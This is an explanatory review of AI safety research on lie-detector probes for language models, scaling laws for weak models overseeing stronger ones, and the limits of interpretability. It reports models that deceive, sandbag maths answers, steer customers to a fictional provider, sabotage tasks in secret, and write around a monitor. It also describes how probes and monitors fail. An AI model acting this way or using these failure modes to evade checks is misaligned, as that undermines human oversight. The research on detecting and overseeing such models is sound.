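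They focused on strategic deception, which they defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. For example, a model might behave well during testing so that its developers release it. To measure how well a detector catches this, researchers need responses they know to be strategically deceptive and others they know to be honest. If the labels are wrong, the measured performance is misleading. If every "deceptive" example in a test were really role-play, a probe that detects only role-play would have a perfect AUROC, but it could miss a model that was trying to mislead its developers.

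A false statement is not enough to show strategic deception, because the model may be mistaken. Smith and colleagues also distinguished strategic deception from simpler kinds, using a framework from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body, which it can't change. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs in order to make an opponent believe something false. A language model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, because it responds to a cue and may have no aim of changing what Alice believes.

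Chughtai and his co-authors focused on strategic deception because developers have other ways to deal with simpler kinds. If a chatbot flatters its users, developers can measure the flattery and adjust the training. A model that deceives strategically might behave differently when it recognises that it is being measured, so examining its activations could be much more important.

It can be hard to tell a model's strategy from a learned reflex. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or just learned to write more harshly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues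 thought the second explanation more likely in such a narrow task, but could not be sure without further tests.

Researchers can investigate by changing the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. The second explanation is more plausible if the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. With a language model, researchers can alter the prompt so that deception would no longer achieve anything, and see whether the model still deceives.

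Such tests require assumptions about what a model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues treated a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. With animals, researchers can usually guess the goal, such as getting food, and infer the belief from the action. With a language model, they don't know what goals, if any, to attribute. They also often have only the model's words as evidence, while the best evidence that someone is lying is an action that contradicts what they say.

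### Problems with existing tests

Many researchers produce examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional situation. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models remain truthful under pressure, the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but began its reply by describing how it snapped to attention and locked eyes with the President. MASK would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues thought the model was treating the prompt as a writing exercise, in which case it was no more trying to deceive anyone than an actor playing a liar.

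They asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models found most of the MASK prompts implausible, and nearly all the models found prompts from real software developers much more plausible. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered an AI safety researcher. These questions may have made the models consider whether the prompts were artificial, so the answers don't prove that the models were aware of this when they replied to the MASK prompts. The stage directions in Gemini's answer are better evidence, because nobody had asked about realism.

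MASK can also mislabel deceptive responses as honest. In one scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents in the building. A model admitted that they did, but invented reassuring details, including that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK counted this as honest because it checks only whether the model lies about one chosen fact.

The insider trading test in Chughtai's first paper has a similar problem to the White House scenario. Its prompt tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona, so the model may lie to its fictional manager without trying to deceive the real user. A detector that recognises this behaviour might still be useful, but the test can't show that it would recognise a model pursuing its own aims.

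Other apparent lies may come from following instructions. An early version of a dataset called Harm Pressure asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. A model trying to deceive the user would probably not admit it, so Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still giving the required letter. The dataset's creators have since made the prompt less heavy-handed.

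The same doubt applies when researchers directly ask models for false arguments. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and their best probes distinguished the two kinds of argument with more than 90 percent accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that this setup might not capture true deception, since the prompts had told the models what to argue.

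A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it said that it was Qwen. Telling it to stop role-playing rarely changed this answer. The same instruction almost always ended Gemini's role-play in the MASK scenarios, and it also worked when the original prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". The researchers concluded that being told it was Qwen had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its answer was false but arguably honest.

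### Possible ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues considered five ways to avoid these difficulties, and thought each could help but none was enough. The first is to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception. However, researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it isn't clear whether a line in a story should count as a falsehood.

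Researchers can also take labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. Smith and co-authors thought this worked for 2025 models, which struggled to plan complex deception without writing it down. But the method would label all unwritten deception as honest, and a detector tested this way might only be recognising words about deceiving people. It may also become less reliable, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues note in *Telling FIBS* (2026).

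The third option is to train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. Smith and Chughtai were optimistic about this when they began the project, but came to think that it mostly replaced one problem with another, because researchers would have to check whether the training had created a belief or only a habit of giving certain answers. If the model had also learned to deny the belief, asking it would not help. The most promising beliefs were those that affect the model's behaviour in other ways.

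They were more hopeful about the fourth option, studying models that carry out real tasks with software tools, because such a model's actions can contradict its words. But those actions usually have several possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.

The last option is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and his co-authors did not rule this out, but they argued that developers would need evidence before acting on an alarm, especially if the action was as costly as delaying a release.

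They also questioned whether all deception leaves a common trace in a model's activations. A chess program may often use a tactic that none of its components represents, because it arrives at the tactic through a new search at each move. If deception arises similarly, better labels would not make a probe reliable.

One proposal in their appendix avoids labels. Two equally skilled AI players play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one of them can use the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is giving it useful information. The game would have to vary, since a detector could otherwise learn to identify who has a reason to lie rather than who is lying. Smith and his co-authors thought the problem was difficult but not hopeless.

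### The original probe on other lies

The following February, Natarajan and colleagues applied the method from Chughtai's first paper to Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, and tested it on ten datasets. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. It did best when a prompt openly asked the model to lie, and worst on a part of MASK where the model was under pressure to deny facts it knew. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully said that the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, but the probe flagged this as deceptive. The researchers suggested that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

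They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, far more than any other factor. The best general-purpose probe raised the mean AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at different kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. In a separate test where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. They recommended that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them most and train a probe for each. That advice is less helpful if a future model deceives in a way nobody has anticipated.

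An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, and it is tempting to conclude that the model has hidden the truth from the probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed that this does not follow. In his experiment, a model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. If researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same. The probe may therefore have learned to detect either one. With rivals they are always opposite, so

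AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the required answer

A probe that tracks the answer a model is required to give will look like a reversed truth detector when that answer is a lie. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to always lie to rivals, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. When Jayabahu added conversations with rivals to the training data, the AUROC rose to 1.000. The activations had contained the secret value all along, but the prompt stated it outright, so the second probe may have read a stored copy. That probe also had about twice as much training data. Jayabahu did not claim that confusing the required answer with the truth explains the failures other researchers had reported.

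Bajwa and Poesio found another reason not to assume that a good probe has located the cause of deception. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from logistic regression detected deception best, but adding a different kind of direction to the activations changed the model's behavior more.

The most direct response to Chughtai's second paper came from AISI in June 2026. Cooney and colleagues, who thanked Chughtai for comments, trained 13 models to keep secrets and looked for evidence that each model believed what it was hiding. One model believed its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating a sentence about the user into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when the user asked directly. In both cases, it stated the belief in its written reasoning. The researchers also checked that the belief affected its answers to new kinds of question.

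They compared these models with ordinary models prompted to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. The type of probe from Chughtai's first paper had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers to some extent, but the threshold set on ordinary chat data no longer separated them.

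Training was not the only cause, since the probe also did no better than chance on an untrained model prompted to keep the user's gender secret. It seems to have had trouble with this kind of lie. A different probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", did well on the prompted version and kept some of its accuracy on the trained models, with a median of 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

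Cooney and colleagues tested four kinds of detector, including probes, on prompted lies across 31 open models. All four tended to work better on more capable models. They concluded that lie detectors may be useful alongside other methods, but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Probes trained on known falsehoods

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They adopted the first workaround and looked for statements that the model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained such a falsehood, and used 152,980 of them for training. A reader could generally identify the falsehoods from the text or from common knowledge. For example, a model gives a false answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and it says yes. Limiting the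 data to such falsehoods makes labelling much easier but leaves out deception that uses only true statements.

Their more complex probes read many tokens across six layers. The main test, SHADE-Arena, gives an AI agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, a harmful second task to carry out in secret. After each step, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compare the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes", which helps cancel out anything about the situation that would raise both scores.

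The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. In a second environment, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was larger at a false positive rate of 1 percent, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model. The probes also needed far less compute to run, and they were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

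These are strong results for monitoring agents, but they only partly answer the objections in Chughtai's second paper. The agents sabotaged their tasks because they were instructed to, and a model with its own reasons for sabotage might differ internally. The 1 percent false alarm rate applies to each step, so if errors were independent, an honest agent would have a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm in 100 steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledged that false positives could make the probes hard to use in practice.

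They also tested whether probes could recognise lies that the text alone doesn't reveal. They used seven of AISI's secret-keeping models and trained an eighth. The probes recognised false denials with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that kept the user's gender secret. The remaining model deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions, and the AUROC for its denials was only 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have been aware of its habit without one. Probes were not clearly necessary for this task, because comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

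The eighth model secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but behaved normally with customers on the free tier. When the model denied having this goal, the probe flagged 94 percent of the denials to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2 percent, but only 2 percent of those to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not in any useful sense believe it has the goal when dealing with free customers. An auditor who tested it only as a free customer would probably find nothing wrong, even with a probe that worked as intended.

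## Engels's scaling laws for overseeing stronger AI systems

A deception probe is one of several tools that might help people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, April 2025), which Engels worked on while still at MIT, studies how the chance of successful supervision changes as the supervised system becomes more capable relative to its supervisor. The researchers had weaker language models try to keep stronger ones in check in four games, then used the results to estimate success rates at larger gaps in ability. At a gap of 400 rating points, wider than any they tested, they estimated a success rate of about 52 percent in one game and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three.

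Engels, Kantamneni and David Baek led the project jointly, with Tegmark as the fourth author, and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The exact percentages rest on some doubtful assumptions. The paper's more lasting contribution is a way to work out the conditions under which people could keep control of a series of increasingly capable AI systems.

### Supervising something smarter

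*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the model or the people did alone. Engels and colleagues studied a harder case than an unreliable assistant, in which the system is trying to defeat its overseer.

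Many plans for controlling very capable AI depend on a trusted system supervising a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next, and so on. A main attraction, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is that people won't have to supervise superhuman systems on their own if this works reliably. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 discusses the idea as "bootstrapping".

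Engels and his coauthors thought the arguments for such plans had been mostly qualitative. In a blog post summarising the paper, they compared these arguments with the numerical limits that American regulators set for other dangerous technologies, such as fewer than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of nuclear reactor operation. Nobody had measured how often oversight fails, so nobody could say whether a plan for overseeing AI met such a standard.

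### From general ability to skill at oversight

The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict the result of a game. They called the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points weaker, the exponent is 1 and its chance is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9 percent. A Guard 200 points weaker wins about 24 percent of the time, and one 800 points weaker wins about 1 percent.

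Each model had a general rating and, for each game, separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers calculated the game ratings from the matches they ran.

The formula uses game ratings, so a Guard whose general rating is 400 points lower than a Houdini's doesn't necessarily have a 9 percent chance of winning. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini with the same general rating are evenly matched, and each extra 100 general points adds 50 to the Houdini's game rating. A Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher than the Guard's then has a game rating only 200 points higher, and the Guard wins 24 percent of the time.

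Engels and colleagues expected the relationship between the two kinds of rating to have three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line. Eventually it plays as well as anyone can, and further ability is of no use, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. As a formula, with x for the general rating,

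game rating = c + m[ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − b)]

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The game rating stays at c until the general rating x reaches a, rises by m points for each additional point of x until x reaches b, and then stays level. The slope m matters most, because it determines how much a player's game rating improves as the player becomes more capable.

They checked this shape with a counting game in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by taking one token and then leaving a multiple of five after every turn. All three phases appeared, and among the strongest models the first player had the higher rating, as expected.

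### The four oversight games

The researchers used 14 language models, with general ratings from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o. They paired the models in every combination, in both roles, and found the game ratings that best reproduced the observed win rates. They left one model out of Debate because it was no longer available, and another out of Wargames because it often refused to play.

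| Game | The Guard's task | Trend as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one hidden opponent among them by discussion and voting | Both roles improve, Guards faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is arguing for the right answer | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberately hidden flaw | Guards start ahead, but Houdinis improve faster |
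| Wargames | Stop an AI at a fictional company from escaping control | Guards improve faster than Houdinis |

Three of the four trends favour the overseer. In Debate, the trend favours the overseer on all four sets of questions, even though the judges could not see the source texts.

Backdoor Code is the worrying exception, since a future model could be better at hiding flaws than at finding them. However, the steep slope for Houdinis may reflect programming skill more than skill at deception. More capable models were more likely to produce a hidden flaw that worked, which is difficult in itself, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models.

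The researchers concluded that a good oversight method should give the overseer an advantage at equal ability, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than the system it oversees. A developer could use these criteria to choose between methods without relying on any particular percentage, and could use the trends to estimate when a method that works now is likely to stop working.

### Small steps or many steps

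Nested oversight divides the gap into smaller steps when it is too large for one Guard. The Guard supervises a model that is only somewhat stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next Guard, and so on up to the most capable system.

The difficulty is that every step has to succeed, because after a failure the next overseer is a system that nobody should trust. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply. Three steps with an 80 percent chance each succeed together only 51 percent of the time:

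0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Adding steps makes each gap smaller, which improves the odds at each step, but it also adds another opportunity to fail. The best number of steps balances the two effects. In the simplest case, where both slopes equal 1, the chance that all n steps succeed is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

Here D is the total gap in general ability, and A is the Guard's advantage, in game points, over a Houdini of equal general ability. Take an invented game with a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400 for the Guard:

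| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 267 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 160 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 8 | 100 | 84.9% | 27.0% |

Four steps work best here, with more than three times the chance of success of a single step, but oversight still fails two-thirds of the time.

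Nesting helps only when the game favours the Guard. If the two roles are evenly matched at equal ability, A is zero, and oversight across a gap of 400 points has a 9 percent chance of succeeding in one step. Splitting the gap into two equal steps raises the chance of success at each to 24 percent but lowers the chance that both succeed to 6 percent. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best in such games.

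At the other extreme, when the game overwhelmingly favours the Guard, they proved that the best number of steps approaches

n* = D × ln(10)/400

This is one step for about every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, and a numerical search gave 9. In some of the simulated games, nesting raised the Guard's chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent.

For the four real games, they extended the fitted lines and searched for the best number of steps at each gap. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger ones, because Houdinis eventually overtake Guards. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a general gap of 400 points were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4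 percent for Wargames.

The 51.7 percent success rate in Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a Guard playing at random almost never wins. An earlier version of the paper summarised all four results as "below 52%", and *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between models, still cites that figure. It makes the results sound much better than they were, since three of the four rates were below 14 percent. The rates fall further as the gap widens. According to the blog post, success is near zero beyond about 1,000 points, although in the paper Debate levels off at around 50 percent.

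### Weak points in the estimates

The ratings of the 14 models span only 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points stronger. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond the strongest model tested and that neither role plateaus, although plateaus had already appeared in the counting game. Oversight will be easier than the paper estimates if Houdinis stop improving first, and harder if Guards do. The strongest model in the study was a version of ChatGPT from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the study's trends may not hold for the models that companies now need to oversee.

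Chatbot Arena ratings are also a rough measure of general ability. People vote for the answer they prefer, which may depend on style as well as competence. In the newsletter *Import AI 411*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) described a critical study of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The study found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested as many as 27 in a single month. This could inflate some companies' ratings, which would distort the fitted slopes. Engels and colleagues cited the same study and called the ratings reasonably reliable but imperfect. The published margins of error, at most eight points for any model, cover chance variation in the votes but not this kind of bias.

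The games were simple, and the Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to act against their overseers, but they could not train the proprietary ones this way. A model that tried to escape without being told to might behave differently, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda later raised the same problem about tests of deception detectors. In Wargames, another language model picked the winner, so the ratings may partly reflect skill at persuading that model.

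Even the favourable Debate result may not apply to ordinary use, where a person usually reads one model's answer with no opponent to challenge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safety methods for AI agents, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in real use.

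The assumption that steps are independent is harder to assess, because the researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains. If three steps each succeed 80 percent of the time, the chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from 40 percent, if no two ever fail together, to 80 percent, if they always fail together. Correlated failures could therefore make a chain safer than multiplying the individual success rates suggests.

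A more serious problem is that the calculation treats a Houdini that loses its game as a fully trusted Guard. Catching a model's misbehaviour once doesn't make the model trustworthy, and a Guard with a subtle undetected flaw might do worse at the next step than its rating predicts. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that errors might build up or fade along a chain, and that they could not tell which from their experiments.

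Clark found the results slightly reassuring. He concluded that a weaker overseer can supervise a much more capable system if it isn't too far behind and can act far more often, perhaps 100 times for every action the stronger system takes. This is plausible, but the games did not test it. In Wargames, for example, both sides submitted five actions per turn. To test Clark's idea, researchers could give the Guard more actions and measure how many rating points each extra action adds.

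### The probability of losing control

Engels and his coauthors hoped that applying the same method to realistic settings would eventually give an estimate of the "Compton constant", their term for the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. The name comes from an apocryphal story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after calculating a chance of less than 3 in 100,000 that it would ignite the atmosphere. They noted that experts' estimates of the constant ranged from negligible to more likely than not.

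Press coverage made the work sound closer to an estimate of real-world risk than it was. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and PC Gamer repeated the figure. That figure is close to the failure rates for Backdoor Code (90.0 percent) and Wargames (90.6 percent) at a gap of 400 points. But those rates describe models playing games under instructions, and the paper leaves a real-world estimate to future work. Tegmark's demand that companies calculate the probability themselves, instead of just saying they feel good about it, doesn't depend on the 90 percent figure.

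Engels does not seem to have treated the failure rates as forecasts either. He reportedly put the chance that AI escapes human control at above 20 percent, which is well below most of those rates.

### Research since the paper

Later researchers have mostly looked for oversight methods that are more likely to succeed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the paper as a study of how oversight scales, and proposes a method with formal guarantees for supervising deployed AI agents. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a person accept a model's claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known upper limit on the chance that it passes a false claim.

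Repeated checks help the overseer in a scheme of this kind. If a false claim has at most a 10 percent chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three. In a nested chain, however, each added step is another chance for oversight to fail. Several independent checks at each step could in principle offset this, but only for claims that a weaker overseer knows how to check.

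Engels and colleagues had also called for tests in realistic training. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) took a step towards this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which studies a method that uses a lie detector to flag suspicious responses while training data is being labelled. The method is meant to address the risk that a model can learn to deceive when training rewards only an approximation of what its developers want.

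*Thinking Out Loud* reports an earlier finding that strong models deceived their weaker supervisors in a range of experiments, and did so more as the gap between them grew. If that holds generally, a wider gap makes the stronger model harder to catch and also makes it misbehave more often. The four games behind the Houdini slopes measure only the first effect, because every Houdini was prompted to misbehave.

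### The link to recursive self-improvement

In nested oversight, each AI system supervises a more capable one, which supervises the next. Recursive self-improvement involves a similar chain, in which each system helps build a more capable successor. A company that lets its models build their successors will probably need some form of nested oversight, because people will gradually become less able to check the work. Engels warned in September 2026 that nobody yet knows how to make AI safe enough for recursive self-improvement. He had already worked out how quickly small risks add up along a chain of increasingly capable systems.

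The paper includes a formula for this. If each round of oversight has a probability p of failing permanently, and a new round begins after every interval τ, then the chance of still being in control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each generation carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after about 6.6 generations. That takes about 6.6 years if a new generation arrives every year, or 3.3 years if one arrives every six months. To keep the total risk over ten generations below 1 in 10,000, the risk per generation would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

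The formula supports Engels's call for slower progress if that means slower growth in ability. Slower growth would allow smaller or less frequent steps and give researchers more time to reduce the risk at each one. Building fewer generations would not help much if each were a larger jump in ability, because larger jumps are harder to oversee.

AI development has instead been speeding up. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR estimated in November 2026 that a year of improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Salvaggio is sceptical of the idea of an intelligence explosion and notes that METR called its estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic had commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

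Developers are nonetheless preparing for models to take over much of this research. Engels's team at DeepMind wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it had begun aligning current Gemini models, which it had previously avoided as a poor guide to future risks. It now thought that near-future versions might drive AI research directly, and that progress on aligning today's models had a good chance of carrying over to them. This bet on the early steps of a chain is reasonable if the next models resemble the current ones, but the calculations in the scaling laws paper suggest that later steps could still fail even if the early ones go well.

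Joe Benton, who joined METR at the same time as Engels, had led Anthropic's scalable oversight team, according to Liu. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he warned that AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years, with abilities that people cannot effectively constrain. He blamed competition for the companies' underinvestment in safety. The four games leave out the risk that a company in a race will choose large steps even when it knows smaller ones would be safer.

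## What both wrote about the limits of interpretability

Supervising a stronger AI system would be much easier if people could read its internals. In 2025 Chughtai and Engels both published views on how well researchers could expect to do this. In January, while at Apollo Research, Chughtai co-wrote a long review of interpretability's unsolved problems and a short post arguing that one of the field's main approaches might be misguided. In December he and Engels were among eight DeepMind researchers who explained why their team no longer aimed to reverse engineer whole networks. Within days, a researcher at OpenAI published a defence of that goal, and the argument continued through 2026.

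### An inventory of unsolved problems

Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described what researchers hoped to do once they had overcome some basic difficulties, above all superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues published a long review of the field's unsolved problems. Chughtai was the second of more than two dozen authors, who also included Nanda, Tegmark and researchers from Anthropic. Many of them had developed the methods under review.

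They began with the methods for reverse engineering a network, which involve splitting it into parts, working out what each part does, and checking the answers. Sparse autoencoders were the leading tool for the first step, but the review cites Engels's results showing that they leave some of the activations unexplained and that a feature such as the day of the week may need more than one dimension.

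The review treats applying interpretability methods as a separate set of problems from improving them. One such problem is monitoring a model for signs of deception. A researcher may have a long list of interpretable features and still not know which of them indicate deception, or how often those indications would be wrong.

The remaining problems are social as well as technical. One social problem is how to make interpretability useful to governments. A regulator can require a company to test what its model does, but requiring the company to explain why the model does it would achieve little until someone has a method that gives trustworthy explanations.

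Sharkey and colleagues still thought progress on these problems could give people greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. The review also cites a more pointed criticism that Chughtai wrote with Lucius Bushnaq, another of the review's authors.

### Features of the data or features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Chughtai and Bushnaq criticised methods that study a layer's activations in isolation. The best-known example is sparse autoencoders, and another is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. They argued that such methods are likely to find "features of the activations", which help describe the activations, rather than the "features of the model" that researchers want, which the network uses in its computations. They gave four reasons why the two may differ.

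A network's activations can contain patterns from the data that the network never uses. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers, x and x², and the network adds them. Its activations will trace a curve, but the network doesn't use the relationship between the two numbers. Given 2 and 7, a pair that isn't on the curve, it still outputs 9. A researcher who saw the curve might wrongly think it was important. Real data contain far more relationships than any network has room to learn, so a language model's activations probably contain many unused patterns.

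Even when a network uses a pattern, it may divide the pattern differently than an autoencoder does. An autoencoder might cover a curve with 500 directions, each for one short segment. The network might use only 100, spaced widely over most of the curve and closely around the few parts that matter for its task. A researcher can't tell which parts matter without looking at what later layers do with them.

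An autoencoder may also merge features that the network keeps apart. For example, a model might represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and read colour and shape separately in its later layers. Describing an object by colour and shape takes two active features, but an autoencoder can use one latent for "red square" and one for each of the other combinations, so that only one is active at a time. It is trained to use few active latents, which favours merging here. In the comments, Chughtai and Bushnaq added that autoencoders don't always merge features. If k features are active in each of two groups, the combinations need k² active latents and the separate features need 2k. Merging is therefore sparser when one feature is active in each group (1 latent against 2), but less sparse when three are (9 against 6). These counts don't show which version the network uses.

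The fourth reason is that networks often need several neurons to compute one thing. A small network could approximate x² like this:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

For x = 3, the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The next layer depends only on the three neurons' activations along the direction (1, 2, 2). Adding (2, −1, 0) to the activations would not change the sum, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The activations alone don't reveal this. The first neuron varies most as x goes from 0 to 3, although it has the smallest weight in the sum.

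In their version, Chughtai and Bushnaq used ten neurons per function and imagined a layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, so each neuron would take part in 20 of them on average. An autoencoder would probably return many directions that no later layer uses. Some might still look meaningful because they would be active on related pieces of text.

They thought this mattered even for someone who only wants to monitor a model. A feature with no clean causal link to the model's computation could mislead the person relying on it.

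*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives the argument some experimental support. Researchers often score a latent by having a language model describe it and checking how well the description matches the text on which the latent is active. These scores failed to separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. The random networks have learned nothing, so much of what looks interpretable in them must come from the text. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a trained network uses the features described. In a milder case, GPT-2 has interpretable calendar circles but can't use them for arithmetic.

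### What the commenters disputed

Several commenters found the examples more convincing than the title. One argued that a layer's activations contain all the information needed for the model's prediction and are still a good place to start. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which was why they had written "may be".

Others suggested testing a feature by changing it and watching the output. The authors accepted that this gives some evidence that the feature has an effect. But a direction that only lies close to one of the model's own features would also have an effect. It also isn't obvious what the output should look like after a successful change.

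The most substantial objection was that researchers need features people can understand, whether or not the model divides things the same way. On this view, someone who finds latents for "red square" and "red circle" has still learned that the model represents red things, and can work out the rest from later layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence would justify studying raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but are mostly unreadable. They thought the whole task was to work out the model's features from its later computations, so anyone who still had to do that afterwards had conceded the point.

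This answers the objection only for a researcher who wants to know how the model works. Someone who wants to catch a model misbehaving can use an imperfect description if it catches the misbehaviour, and can test whether it does.

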